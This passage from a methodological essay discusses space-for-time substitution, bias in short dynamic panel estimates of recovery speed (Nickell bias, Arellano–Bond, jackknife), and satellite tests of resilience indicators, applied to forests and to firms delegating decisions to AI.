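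A system approaching a tipping point cannot meet the second requirement, because its average and its autocorrelation are supposed to change. Substitution needs something narrower: the units at a given value of the driver must behave as any one of them would if the driver stayed at that value. This holds if

- all units follow the same dynamics;
- all units tip at the same value of the driver;
- each unit has had time to settle under its present conditions;
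- a unit's behaviour depends on the driver's present value and not on its past values;
- no unmeasured difference that affects the outcome varies with the stage units have reached.

Where forest and savanna are both stable under the same rainfall, which one a site supports depends on its history. An analyst therefore has to compare forests only with other forests and analyze savannas separately.

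An unmeasured difference can reverse a result. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones, but anyone who speeds up makes more. In a linear model,

slope across units = slope within a unit + b × g

where b is the effect of the unmeasured difference on the outcome and g is how much that difference changes for each step in the driver. Suppose typing ten words a minute faster adds two errors per page, but typists who are ten words a minute faster also have enough extra practice to avoid five. The slope across typists is then 2 − 5 = −3, although the slope for every single typist is +2.

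### Inferring stability from how common a state is

The best-known use of substitution to study tipping points concerns tropical forest and savanna, which is grassland with scattered trees. Savanna grass carries fires that kill young trees, while a closed forest shades out the grass and keeps fire away. If this feedback is strong enough, the same climate can support either forest or savanna.

Hirota and colleagues (2011), in *Global Resilience of Tropical Forest and Savanna to Critical Transitions*, looked for forest and savanna as separate states in satellite estimates of tree cover for one-kilometre squares in Africa, Australia and South America. Cover clustered around 80 per cent (forest) and 20 per cent (savanna), with a third group of almost treeless squares. Values near 60 and 5 per cent were rare, and the researchers concluded that they were unstable. Staver, Archibald and Levin (2011),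 in *The Global Extent and Determinants of Savanna and Forest*, found two clusters of tree cover in the parts of Africa and South America that get 1,000 to 2,500 millimetres of rain a year and have a dry season shorter than seven months. Under those conditions, only fire distinguished savanna from forest.

The step from frequency to stability has a formula behind it. Let U(x) be the height of the landscape of valleys and hills at tree cover x, so that the slope of U supplies the pull:

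dx = −U′(x) dt + σ dW

Over a very long time, such a system spends a share of its time p(x) near each value, and

U(x) = −(σ²/2) ln p(x) + constant

If 80 per cent cover is ten times as common as 60 per cent cover, the hilltop at 60 per cent is 1.15σ² higher than the valley floor at 80 per cent. Hirota and colleagues computed such landscapes for different levels of rainfall.

The formula treats thousands of places as if they were one place observed at thousands of different times. This works only if each place has switched between forest and savanna often enough that its starting state no longer matters. Staver and colleagues think that savannas in areas now wet enough for forest probably date from drier periods. If so, the number of savanna squares partly reflects a past climate and is a poor measure of how deep the savanna valley is today.

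The same problem affects Hirota and colleagues' maps of forest resilience. They scored each forest by the share of places with the same rainfall that are forested, which they estimated by fitting an S-shaped curve (logistic regression). Forests in the central-eastern and south-eastern Amazon scored low. But Aleman (2023), in a letter to *Science*, points out that other researchers have used a very similar regression to argue that forest and savanna are not alternative states. The curve shows how often forest occurs at each level of rainfall, and it could arise whether or not forest and savanna are alternative states.

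### Hills, valleys and apparent tipping points

Hirota and colleagues acknowledged that their sites differed in topography, soil, rainfall variability and human pressure. Higgins, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the alternative ecosystem states proposition in the African savanna-forest domain*, describe a simulation in which a difference in topography creates the appearance of two stable states. Forest grows wherever soil moisture is at least 0.4 and savanna grows everywhere else, so each place has only one possible state. Valleys hold more water than hilltops under the same rainfall, so at intermediate rainfall the valleys are forest and the hilltops are savanna. An analyst who knew only the rainfall would find both states under conditions that seemed identical. A model that also includes whether each site is on a hill or in a valley predicts every site correctly.

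Higgins and colleagues also compared published maps of where in Africa both states are supposed to be possible, and found that the maps contradict one another. They accept the theory but do not yet find the evidence convincing.

Staver and colleagues had looked for a hidden difference of this kind in soil texture. It did not separate savanna from forest at intermediate rainfall, though they warned that global soil maps might be too coarse to show a difference. Zwaan, Staal and colleagues (2026), in *Topography is a Major Determinant of Forest–Savanna Distributions in Mosaic Landscapes*, worked at a much finer scale. They studied 10,618 landscapes in Central Africa, each about ten kilometres across and containing both forest and savanna. For each landscape, they trained a separate model to predict from the terrain whether a 30-metre pixel had closed or open tree cover. The models classified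 75 per cent of pixels correctly on average, against 50 per cent for guessing.

A single model for the whole region was only 63 per cent accurate. Forest occupies the valleys in some landscapes and the higher ground in others, so its relation to topography differs between sites. The 75 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the influence of terrain. Accuracy was highest in the flattest landscapes, where the most useful variable was a pixel's height relative to everything within five kilometres. That height changes slowly from place to place, so a model could use it as a proxy for location and predict where forest occurs without capturing the cause. Topography can also affect forest by sheltering some slopes from fire, so accurate predictions from terrain do not rule out the feedback.

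### Comparing the gradient with change over time

In *Remotely sensed resilience of tropical forests*, Verbesselt, Umlauf and colleagues (2016) used satellite images to study recovery in tropical forests around the world. They computed autocorrelation over time, then compared forests with different rainfall. Autocorrelation rose steeply as mean annual rainfall fell towards levels that earlier work had identified as critical. This is useful support because it relies on recovery rather than on how many places happen to be forested.

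The gradient is still a comparison between places, though. Drier forests contain different species, and if dry spells there last longer, the shocks themselves are more correlated over time, which raises autocorrelation without any loss of stability. The gradient also doesn't show that autocorrelation rises in any one forest as that forest dries.

Singh, van der Ent and colleagues (2022), in *Hydroclimatic adaptation critical to the resilience of tropical forests*, followed the same places through time. They sampled a million 250-metre pixels each in South America and Africa, leaving out land under human use, and compared average tree cover in 2000–2002 with that in 2017–2019. Cover changed little where it was above 75 or below 10 per cent, and most where it was between 30 and 60 per cent, as expected if the snapshot had identified the unstable values correctly.

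So the substitution passed a real test, but a system without a tipping point could pass it too. If tree cover followed a smooth S-shaped curve, with a single state at each level of rainfall, pixels with intermediate cover would still change most. On a logistic curve, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of tree cover, so the same small shift in climate would change cover 2.8 times as much in a pixel at 50 per cent as in one at 90 per cent.

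The substitution worked less well for estimating how resilient particular forests are. Singh and colleagues estimated how much soil water each ecosystem can store within reach of its roots for use in dry periods. In South America, this storage rose to as much as 600 millimetres as rainfall declined, while tree cover stayed between 75 and 85 per cent. The forests had adapted underground, which a map of tree cover does not show. Below about 60 per cent cover, storage stopped rising.

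A resilience score based on rainfall alone misses this adaptation. When the researchers added root storage, their estimate rose for much of the Congo rainforest but changed little for the Amazon. The new score also matched observed changes in tree cover better. The researchers suggest that grasses in the Congo use water efficiently and leave more for the trees, so forest there can persist with modest storage. Like a forest with deep roots, a firm might have reserves that a survey of delegation would not record, such as retired staff who would come back in an emergency.

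### Fast and slow responses

Even a correct gradient between places may describe change on the wrong timescale. In *Divergent Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities of Forest Biomass to Climate*, Yang and Anderegg (2026) estimated how the carbon in living trees varies with temperature, both between neighbouring places and from year to year in the same place between 2000 and 2019. The middle 80 per cent of estimates ranged from a loss of 7.8 to a gain of 5.0 tonnes of carbon per hectare per degree of warming between places, and from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.0 over time. The two estimates often had opposite signs in the same location. When Yang and Anderegg projected them to 2100, the differences between places implied that climate change would reduce forest carbon, while the changes over time implied a slight increase.

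Satellite error probably explains some of the gap in size, but they argue that it should not reverse the sign. Their explanation is that a 20-year record captures how existing trees cope with good and bad years, whereas differences between places also reflect species and soils that took far longer to develop. The spatial estimate is therefore a poor guide to the next decade, but it could still be the better guide to the distant future, which is hard to check.

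Other tests fit this account. *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients* reports that temperature affects the seasonal timing of plants in Europe similarly across sites and over time. This timing can respond to temperature within the year. Banet and Trexler (2013), in *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models*, predicted how a small fish, the bluefin killifish, responds when marshes dry out. Models built from differences between sites did about as well as models built from histories, and sometimes better, as long as predictions stayed within the observed range. By contrast, *Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations* found, using 23 years of data on mountain birds, that spatial and temporal differences in climate affected populations in different directions, even within a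 species.

Banet and Trexler suggest that substitution works best where sites hold similar species, organisms move freely between them and responses are quick. However, strong exchange of organisms between units also reduces the variance among them, which a snapshot indicator relies on.

### People as units

Psychologists can test ergodicity more easily than ecologists because they can question the same people many times in a month. Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six datasets of this kind. In one, 78 people reported their moods four times a day for 30 days. The correlation between fear and avoiding activities was 0.46 across people at one moment, but averaged 0.23 within a person over time. The sample combined 43 patients with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people, and lasting differences between such groups would raise the correlation across people.

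In four of the nine correlations they examined across the six datasets, the average individual's correlation matched the group's. But individuals varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation two to four times that of the correlations from successive cross-sections. Each cross-section contained the same people and had little reason to differ from the next, so the spread between individuals is more informative than this ratio. For fear and avoidance, that spread was 0.23, as large as the average correlation, so if the correlations follow a bell curve, about one person in six avoided activities *less* when more afraid.

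### Three regions in the wrong order

Suppose three regions delegate 25, 35 and 45 per cent of some set of decisions to AI, and their tipping thresholds are 30, 50 and 70 per cent respectively. Near a fold, the recovery rate λ falls with the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, so let λ = 0.1 × √(threshold − delegation) per quarter. Shocks have size σ = 1 in all three regions.

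| Region | Delegation | Threshold | Distance left | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 30% | 5 points | 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| B | 35% | 50% | 15 points | 0.39 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| C | 45% | 70% | 25 points | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The region that delegates the least work is the closest to tipping. If each region delegated four points more, autocorrelation would rise in every region, to 0.90 in A, 0.72 in B and 0.63 in C. But regions that delegate more have lower autocorrelation, so an analyst who plotted one against the other might wrongly conclude that delegating more makes a region more stable.

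The reversal appears whenever thresholds rise faster than delegation from one region to the next. This is plausible because a region with many skilled workers and good manual backups can safely delegate more, and may choose to for that reason. If every region stayed exactly 15 points below its own threshold, all three would have an autocorrelation of 0.68. Delegation would then appear to have no effect on stability, although it weakens recovery in every region.

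Autocorrelation correctly ranks A as the region in most danger. The mistake comes from using the level of delegation to measure how far each region has moved along a common path, not from the indicators themselves. Ranking regions by their measured recovery avoids that mistake, as long as their shocks are comparable.

### Why firms that use AI form a poor gradient

Firms that adopt AI early are a self-selected group. They may have more technical staff, more routine work or bolder managers, any of which could affect how well they cope when the AI fails. A firm with strong engineers might both delegate sooner and recover faster, which would make delegation look safer than it is. A firm in financial trouble might also delegate sooner, to save wages, which would bias the comparison the other way. Without data on why firms adopted AI, an analyst cannot tell the direction of the error.

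Firms that adopt later also start with better AI models. A firm that started in 2025 could delegate work in its first month that no early adopter could have delegated in its first year, so the early adopters' path is a poor guide to the later firm's. And if the driver is AI capability, as in Park and colleagues' model, firms compared at a single date will differ little in it, because most can buy the same AI models.

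Few firms will have settled, either. Suppose the level of delegation at which a firm would settle rises by v points a quarter, and the firm closes the gap at the recovery rate λ. The firm ends up v/λ points behind that level. With v = 2, a firm with a return time of two quarters is 4 points behind, and one with a return time of two years is 16 points behind. A survey would find less delegation at the slower firm, even though both are heading for the same level. Low delegation would then go with slow recovery, which reverses the gradient again, this time without any difference in thresholds.

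If skills are slow to return, two firms that delegate the same share of their decisions may differ because of their pasts. One may have reached 35 per cent while increasing its delegation, with its experienced staff still in place. Another may have cut back from 60 per cent to 35 after its experienced staff left. Huang and Vishnoi's model has two stable outcomes, which is a reason to expect such firms to behave differently.

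Firms also copy one another. If a hundred firms copy five leaders, their histories are closer to five independent cases than to a hundred. Sharing AI suppliers makes this worse, since one supplier's failure can disturb many firms at once.

More seriously, each firm's decision can change the conditions for the rest. The first firm to delegate most of its accounting can hire accountants from its competitors if the system fails, but the last may find nobody to hire. The last firm's threshold is lower because the others went first, and even a careful study of the early adopters would not reveal that.

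### Aligning firms by adoption date

A partial remedy is to count time from the quarter in which each firm adopted AI and compare firms the same number of quarters after adoption. This avoids mixing new adopters with firms that have used AI for three years. Subtracting each firm's level before adoption also removes lasting differences in level between firms. If adoption dates are well spread out, an outside event such as a recession reaches firms at different stages, so it no longer looks like an effect of AI at one particular stage.

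The mix of firms can change along a timeline measured from adoption. Suppose equal numbers of firms adopted at the start of 2023, 2024 and 2025, with autocorrelations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 that never change. At the end of 2026, all three groups have data for the first eight quarters after adoption, and the average is 0.70. Only the 2023 and 2024 groups have data for the next four quarters, so the average rises to 0.75. Only the 2023 group has data for the last four, and the average reaches 0.80. The rising curve looks like an early warning, although autocorrelation has not changed in any firm. Plotting each group separately reveals the error but leaves fewer firms in each curve.

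Better models are harder to correct for. An analyst might want to separate the effect of experience with AI (a per quarter since adoption), of having adopted later (b per quarter) and of new models that reach everyone (c per calendar quarter):

outcome = a × quarters since adoption + b × adoption quarter + c × calendar quarter

The calendar quarter always equals the adoption quarter plus the number of quarters since adoption. Raising the slopes for adoption quarter and quarters since adoption by 1, while lowering the slope for calendar quarter by 1, therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, and no number of firms can separate the three trends. Adding firms without AI does not solve the problem, because they show what a recession does but not how a better model affects a firm that relies on one. The analyst needs outside information, such as a record of which model each firm used and when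 it switched.

The adoption date may also be the wrong starting point. A firm can buy a chatbot in 2023 but not let it act unchecked until 2026, and its risk depends mainly on the later date. Aligning units by the right date still does not make their thresholds equal. An analyst who followed regions A, B and C from their own starting points would correctly find that recovery weakened in all three as delegation rose. But when region A tipped at 30 per cent, the analyst could not tell from this whether the limits for B and C were 31 per cent or 70.

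## Estimating recovery speed from many short records

To rank firms by how fast they recover, instead of by how much they delegate, an analyst needs an estimate of the recovery rate itself. Economists estimate such rates from short panels with the model

x(i,t) = a(i) + φ x(i,t−1) + e(i,t)

Here x(i,t) is firm i's value at date t, and e(i,t) is a new shock. The constant a(i) gives each firm its own usual value, a(i)/(1 − φ). The coefficient φ is the lag-one autocorrelation of the firm's fluctuations. If reports are Δt apart,

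λ = −ln(φ)/Δt

and the return time is 1/λ. Pooling firms that share one φ supplies plenty of data, but nobody knows the a(i), and both simple ways of dealing with them give a badly wrong φ.

### Too slow or too fast

Suppose an analyst ignores the a(i) and fits a single line through every firm's pairs of successive reports. In the earlier example of complaints that firms resolve without AI, the firms' usual values had a variance S of 36 and their fluctuations a variance Φ of 1. A bank near 78 per cent in one report will be near 78 in the next, however fast it recovers. The slope of the line is

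estimated φ = (S + φΦ)/(S + Φ)

If the true φ is 0.63, the estimate is 0.99. With reports 12 weeks apart, a return time of six months would appear to be 23 years.

The obvious remedy, subtracting each firm's average over its own reports, makes recovery look too fast. Economists call this the within-group estimator. Departures from an average add up to zero, so if one report is above the average, others must be below it. If a firm's five reports are pure noise, with a true φ of zero, the estimate is −0.25. Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, derived formulas for this error, now known as Nickell bias, and showed that adding more units to the panel does not remove it.

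Ignoring lasting differences between units overestimates φ and subtracting each unit's average underestimates it, so the true value should lie between the two estimates. Arellano and Bond (1991), in *Some Tests of Specification for Panel Data*, simulated 100 units at seven dates with a true φ of 0.5. The first estimate averaged 0.72 and the second 0.40. The second would have averaged about 0.22 without the outside variable that also drove the simulated outcome. Nickell had argued that such variables make the bias worse, but Phillips and Sul (2007), in *Bias in dynamic panel estimation with fixed effects*, showed that they usually reduce it.

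### Five reports, 12 weeks apart

Suppose firms report every 12 weeks and take six months, or 26 weeks, to recover. The true φ is then e^(−12/26) = 0.63. Five reports contain four transitions from one report to the next, so T = 4. For firms whose fluctuations have already settled into their normal range, Nickell's formula is

bias = −A/B

A = [T − (1 − φ^T)/(1 − φ)] / [T(1 − φ)]

B = [(T − 1)/(1 − φ²)] × {1 − [2φ/((1 − φ)(T − 1))] × [1 − (1 − φ^T)/(T(1 − φ))]}

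Subtracting the averages creates a false link between each shock and the value before it, and A measures this link. B measures how much those earlier values vary around their averages. Here A is 1.16 and B is 2.54, so the bias is −0.46 and the estimate is 0.17, even with an unlimited number of firms. An analyst would conclude that firms recover in seven weeks.

Adding more units narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias in the estimate. Dhaene and Jochmans (2015), in *Split-Panel Jackknife Estimation of Fixed-Effect Models*, simulated 100 units with four transitions each and a true φ of 0.5. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value.

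More dates do help. The table assumes the same firms, with a true φ of 0.63 and a true return time of 26 weeks.

| Reports | Time covered | Estimated φ | Implied return time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 months | 0.17 | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 2 years | 0.43 | 14 weeks |
| 20 | 4.4 years | 0.54 | 19 weeks |
| 40 | 9 years | 0.59 | 23 weeks |

For long panels the bias is roughly −(1 + φ)/T, so doubling the number of transitions, T, halves it. Most of the improvement comes from the extra years. If the firms reported every four weeks over the same 11 months, each would supply 13 reports, but the implied return time would rise only from seven weeks to ten.

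Subtracting a separate trend from each firm makes the bias much worse. With five reports, the bias is −0.93, which turns a φ of 0.63 into −0.30. Phillips and Sul simulated 1,000 units with three transitions and a true φ of 0.9. After they removed the trends, the estimate was −0.53, so strongly persistent data appeared to reverse direction at every step.

### Working back from the bias

The bias is a known function of φ and T, so an analyst can find the φ that would produce the observed estimate. With five reports, an estimate of 0.17 corresponds to a φ of 0.63. When Phillips and Sul tried this on 1,000 simulated units with five transitions, it removed almost all of the bias. Hausman and Pinkovskiy (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models*, similarly calculate the bias as a function of φ and solve for φ.

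Correcting the bias makes the estimate of φ less precise. With five reports, true values of φ from 0 to 1 produce uncorrected estimates from only −0.25 to 0.40. Stretching that range back out magnifies sampling error, by a factor of about 1.6 when φ is near 0.63. The correction also assumes that firms started within their normal range of fluctuation and that no shock hit many of them at once. Common shocks make the bias vary randomly from one panel to the next, even with an unlimited number of firms.

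Zhang (2026), in *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters*, avoids the assumption about starting values by correcting the equation that the analyst solves for φ instead of the finished estimate. The bias in that equation depends on A but not on B, and firms' starting values affect only B. The method works for any panel with at least two transitions, provided that the shocks are uncorrelated over time and equally large in every period. But Zhang warns that short panels contain little information about φ when fluctuations are very persistent.

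### Earlier values as instruments

Arellano and Bond's method removes the a(i) by subtracting each firm's previous report instead of its average:

x(i,t) − x(i,t−1) = φ[x(i,t−1) − x(i,t−2)] + e(i,t) − e(i,t−1)

The shock e(i,t−1) affects both sides, so an ordinary regression would still be biased. The value x(i,t−2) came before both shocks and is unrelated to them, but it does help predict the change from t−2 to t−1, because a firm above its usual value tends to fall back. It can therefore serve as an instrument, a variable that isolates the part of that change unrelated to the shocks:

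φ = [covariance of x(i,t−2) with the later change] / [covariance of x(i,t−2) with the earlier change]

If fluctuations have a variance of 1 and φ is 0.63, the covariances are −0.233 and −0.37, and their ratio is 0.63. Arellano and Bond use every earlier report as an instrument, not just one. In their simulation, the estimate averaged 0.49 when the true value was 0.5, but it varied about two and a half times as much between runs as the within-group estimate.

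The loss of precision can be much larger when firms differ a lot. Suppose the 100 firms with a structural spread of 36 had only three reports each. Most of the variation in x(i,t−2) would then reflect lasting differences between firms, and its correlation with the next change would be only −0.07. An analyst would need more than 30,000 firms to reach a standard error of 0.1. More reports per firm would reduce this number by supplying more instruments. The method also weakens as φ approaches 1, because the earlier values of a firm that hardly recovers barely predict its next change, so it is least precise close to a tipping point. *X-Differencing and Dynamic Panel Model Estimation* (Han, Phillips and Sul, 2010) proposes a different way of subtracting earlier values that retains its signal there.

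The instruments are valid only if the shocks are uncorrelated over time. Arellano and Bond's test of this needs at least five dates, so a panel with five reports has just enough. In their simulations, which had seven dates, the test detected a correlation of 0.2 between successive shocks in fewer than half of the runs. Errors in the survey answers also make x(i,t−2) invalid as an instrument, because the same error appears in the change it is used to predict. The analyst then has to use earlier reports, which predict the changes less well.

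### Splitting the panel in half

Dhaene and Jochmans' method needs no formula for the bias. Because the bias is roughly proportional to 1/T, it is about twice as large in half the panel. The analyst therefore estimates φ from the full panel and from each half, and calculates

corrected φ = 2 × (full-panel estimate) − (average of the two half-panel estimates)

With five reports, each half has two transitions and gives an estimate of −0.19. The corrected value is 2 × 0.17 + 0.19 = 0.53, which implies a return time of 19 weeks instead of seven. Some bias remains because the bias is not exactly proportional to 1/T in such a short panel.

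The table compares methods in Dhaene and Jochmans' simulation of 100 units with four transitions and a true φ of 0.5. The simple correction adds (1 + estimate)/T to the within-group estimate.

| Method | Average bias | 95% intervals that contain the true φ |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group | −0.41 | 0% |
| Simple correction | −0.14 | 50% |
| Half-panel jackknife | −0.08 | 68% |
| Arellano–Bond instruments | −0.05 | 92% |

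The jackknife also assumes that the process is the same in both halves, which is a serious limitation for early warning. If firms recover more slowly in the second half, the half-panel estimates no longer differ from the full-panel estimate only because they use shorter records, as the correction assumes. Dhaene and Jochmans provide a test that compares the halves, but a rejection could mean a trend, unusual starting values or a real loss of stability.

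The method is still used for related problems. *xtlp* (2026), a Stata command, applies it to local projections, which estimate how an outcome changes at successive dates after an event. Local projections have Nickell bias even without a lagged outcome in the equation, and they often understate the damage after a financial crisis. *Back to Feedback* (2025) describes the general problem as feedback from past outcomes to later explanatory variables. A firm that delegates less after an AI failure creates this feedback, so an analyst who uses delegation to explain failures has to correct for it too.

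### When firms recover at different speeds

All of these methods assume that every firm has the same φ. Pesaran and Smith (1995), in *Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels*, showed that pooling can be highly misleading when φ differs between firms. Suppose half the firms have a φ of 0.3, the other half have a φ of 0.9, and all receive shocks of the same size. The slower firms fluctuate more, so they have more influence on the fitted slope. Even with very long records, the pooled estimate is 0.80, although the average φ is 0.60.

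The alternative is to estimate φ separately for each unit and average the results. Pesaran, Shin and Smith (1999) call this the mean group estimator in *Pooled mean group estimation of dynamic heterogeneous panels*. It requires long records because the bias in a single firm's estimate is roughly −(1 + 3φ)/T, and averaging over firms does not remove it. For a φ of 0.63 and 40 transitions, this bias is −0.07, compared with −0.04 for a pooled estimate. Pesaran and Smith illustrated their results with 30 years of data on 38 British industries, but no AI panel is nearly that long.

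Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Heterogeneous Autoregressions in Short T Panel Data Models*, estimate the average φ and its variance across units in short panels without estimating each unit's φ. In simulations, their estimate of the average performed very well with moderate numbers of units, but their estimate of the variance required far more units. The variance matters because the firms nearest a tipping point are in the upper tail of the distribution of φ. If φ rose from 0.60 to 0.95 in a tenth of firms and stayed the same in the rest, the average would increase by only 0.035.

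### Persistence in yes/no data

Many surveys ask only whether a firm uses AI. For a group of similar firms, the autocorrelation of their answers is

φ = (share of users who still use AI at the next report) − (share of non-users who have started)

φ can be high even when recovery is not weak. A firm that has paid to install a system and train its staff will often keep it through a bad quarter, because dropping it would waste that money. Suppose the benefit of AI to each firm is drawn at random every 12 weeks, independently of earlier draws. Firms adopt when the benefit is more than one standard deviation above average and stop when it is more than one below. About 16 per cent of non-users then start and 16 per cent of users stop between reports, which gives a φ of 0.68 and an apparent return time of 31 weeks. If higher set-up costs widen both thresholds to two standard deviations, φ rises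 to 0.95 and the apparent return time to five years, even though every disturbance to the benefit still disappears by the next report.

Arellano and Bond give a similar warning about their study of employment in 140 British companies, where the short-run dynamics reflect a mix of adjustment costs, expectations and how firms make decisions. Continuous data reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. The share of complaints that staff resolve can recover gradually after an AI failure, while a yes/no answer usually does not change.

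Lasting differences between firms are also harder to remove from yes/no answers. A sample containing only firms that always use AI and firms that never do would produce a φ of 1, even if no firm were slow to recover. Once a model gives each firm its own tendency to say yes, a firm that never changes its answer provides no information about persistence, and most firms may give the same answer in all five reports.

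Dhaene and Jochmans simulated such a model with seven reports and a true persistence coefficient of 0.5, which is on a different scale from φ. The uncorrected estimate averaged −0.12. The half-panel jackknife overshot to 0.75, and it cannot be applied directly to this model with fewer than seven reports.

### Comparing groups and cohorts

To look for a warning, an analyst could compare φ between firms that delegate little and firms that delegate a lot, or between successive cohorts over their first five reports after adoption. These comparisons still need the bias corrections, because the bias may differ between groups and so may not cancel.

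This nearly works under good conditions. If one group's return time is six months and another's is a year, the true values of φ are 0.63 and 0.79. With five reports per firm, the within-group estimates are 0.17 and 0.27. These estimates rank the groups correctly, but the gap between them is more than a third smaller than the true gap. With about 250 firms in each group, the estimated gap would be twice its standard error.

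But the bias also depends on where firms start. Suppose both groups have a true φ of 0.63, but one consists of settled firms and the other of recent adopters, which typically start twice as far from their eventual usual value as ordinary fluctuations would put them. The recent adopters' large initial movement towards that value increases B, which reduces the bias. The estimate is 0.35 for the recent adopters and 0.17 for the settled firms. This false gap is almost twice as large as the one produced by a real doubling of the return time.

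Comparing cohorts at the same time since adoption helps only if each cohort starts equally far from its usual value. Later adopters have better AI models, so they may reach their usual value sooner. If the first cohort starts twice as far from its usual value as fluctuations would put it, and a later one starts within its normal range, the estimate falls from 0.35 to 0.17, which could hide a real slowdown in recovery.

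Uneven growth has a similar effect. If settled firms' trends have a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points per report, as in the earlier example, the estimate rises from 0.17 to 0.31. Removing each firm's trend would bring back the much larger bias of −0.93. Firms that leave the panel also distort the comparison. Arellano and Bond's method allows for departures only if they are random, but a firm that fails to recover may go bankrupt and stop reporting. The group with more bankruptcies could then appear to recover faster.

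The analyst should therefore correct each group's estimate before comparing them, preferably with a method that does not depend on starting values. The analyst can then simulate the groups with the same φ but their own observed starting values, trends and rates of departure, to see how large a gap to expect by chance or from the remaining bias. If the simulated groups differ as much as the real ones, the data provide no evidence that recovery has slowed.

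## Checking indicators against observed recoveries

Even a well-corrected φ is estimated from small, everyday fluctuations, but people usually worry about how a firm or a forest would cope with a large shock. The strongest available test is to find units that suffered a large disturbance, measure how fast they recovered, and check whether an indicator computed beforehand predicted that speed. Nobody has records of such recoveries for AI in firms, but satellite archives record thousands of droughts, fires and other sudden losses of vegetation.

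A successful test could support three claims. The weakest is that places with a higher indicator recover more slowly than other places (ranking). The next is that when the indicator rises in one place, recovery there has slowed (tracking). The strongest is that the indicator shows a tipping point is approaching (prediction).

### Eleven thousand disturbances

The largest test, a global study from 2022, used two satellite records of vegetation. One relied on microwaves, which respond to the density of leaves and wood, and covered 1992 to 2017 in squares about 25 kilometres wide. The other measured greenness from 1981 to 2015. The researchers worked in six steps:

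1. They reduced each record to two values a month and removed trends and seasonal cycles.
2. To find abrupt drops, they slid a nine-month window along the record and compared the average of its first half with that of its second. They kept the most extreme 1 per cent of changes, and required a minimum fall in the raw data.
3. They compared the five years before and after each drop, to exclude places that had moved to a different state.
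4. From the lowest point, they fitted an exponential curve, e^(−λt), to the next five years. This gave a measured recovery rate λ and an R², the share of the variation that the curve explains.
5. They computed the autocorrelation and variance over the five years before the drop.
6. They compared these with the values that the standard model of fluctuations predicts for the measured λ.

For example, a place that recovers at a rate of 0.2 per half-month should have had an autocorrelation of e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 before the disturbance.

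The microwave data yielded 11,538 disturbances at 10,620 locations with an R² above 0.2. Typical values of both indicators followed the predicted curves well, but recovery rates estimated from autocorrelation were mostly too low and those estimated from variance were mostly too high. The researchers therefore recommend converting an indicator into a recovery rate with the relationship they observed rather than the theoretical one. Someone studying firms would also need observed recoveries to make that conversion.

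Greenness matched the theory much less well, probably because grass can turn a burnt forest green again long before the trees return.

The match also improved when the researchers kept only recoveries with an R² above 0.5 instead of 0.1. Poor fits add noise, so the match should improve if the theory is right. But the theory predicts an exponential recovery, so discarding poor fits also discards some of the places where the theory fails.

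Individual locations varied widely around the curve, so good agreement in typical values does not show that the indicator works for a single place. The comparison also pooled all types of vegetation, so part of the match may come from differences between types, such as forest and grassland. Runge, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Terrestrial Ecosystem Resilience Using Earth Observation Data*, urge care with such comparisons because natural systems differ in their dynamics.

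Finding disturbances in the record itself can also pick up ordinary fluctuations, because every record has a most extreme 1 per cent, even if nothing hit the place from outside. A large ordinary fluctuation fades at the same rate, λ, that sets the autocorrelation, so it will match the theory without providing any evidence about fires or droughts. Requiring a minimum fall should remove many of these cases, but the researchers acknowledge that some may remain.

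### Why agreement between two indicators is weak evidence

Smith and Boers, two of the same researchers, then tried a check that needs no disturbances. In *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density*, they estimated λ from autocorrelation and separately from variance, and treated disagreement between the two estimates as a sign of unreliability. They used five measures of vegetation from a single type of sensor, because a record combined from several sensors can show false changes. For example, if a newer sensor is less noisy, autocorrelation rises even though the vegetation has not changed.

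The two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 across locations in closed shrublands, but only 0.22 in evergreen broadleaf forest, which has about eight times as much biomass. Smith and Boers concluded that these estimates are unreliable in dense forests.

However, the algebraic link that Liu and colleagues found makes the two estimates agree almost by construction. Suppose an analyst predicts each value in a record from the one before. The prediction errors then make up a share 1 − φ² of the variance. The variance-based estimate uses that share, and with a time step of 1 it works out as

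λ = −½ ln(1 − error share) = −½ ln(φ²) = −ln φ

which is the estimate from autocorrelation. If φ is 0.6, the error share is 64 per cent and both estimates are 0.51. Even a series of random values, with no recovery behind it, shows the same dependence.

Missing data weaken the correlation between the two estimates, because one missing value removes two pairs from the autocorrelation but only one value from the variance. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the correlation fell from 0.81 with 1 per cent of values missing to 0.21 with 20 per cent missing. Real greenness records lack about 1.6 per cent of values in closed shrublands and 66 per cent in evergreen broadleaf forest, largely because of clouds. When Liu and colleagues simulated identical dynamics everywhere and removed the share of values that is missing in each type of vegetation, they largely reproduced the pattern that Smith and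 Boers had found.

The advice to be careful in rainforests still holds, because a record missing two thirds of its values is a poor basis for any estimate. But agreement between the indicators mainly shows that the record is complete. In *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, an earlier version of the study, Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025) recommend comparison with observed recoveries as the sounder check. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest* (2023) also compares indicators with one another, checking neighbour correlation against autocorrelation and variance.

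### Forests that declined, and a drought trait

Forzieri, Dakos and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging signals of declining forest resilience under climate change*, tested whether autocorrelation had risen before sudden declines in forests without significant human activity. They defined an abrupt decline as a growing season in which greenness fell between one and six standard deviations below its average for the previous ten years. For each decline between 2010 and 2020, they computed the trend in autocorrelation from 2000 to the year before the decline. They used a statistical model to remove changes caused by the weather becoming more autocorrelated.

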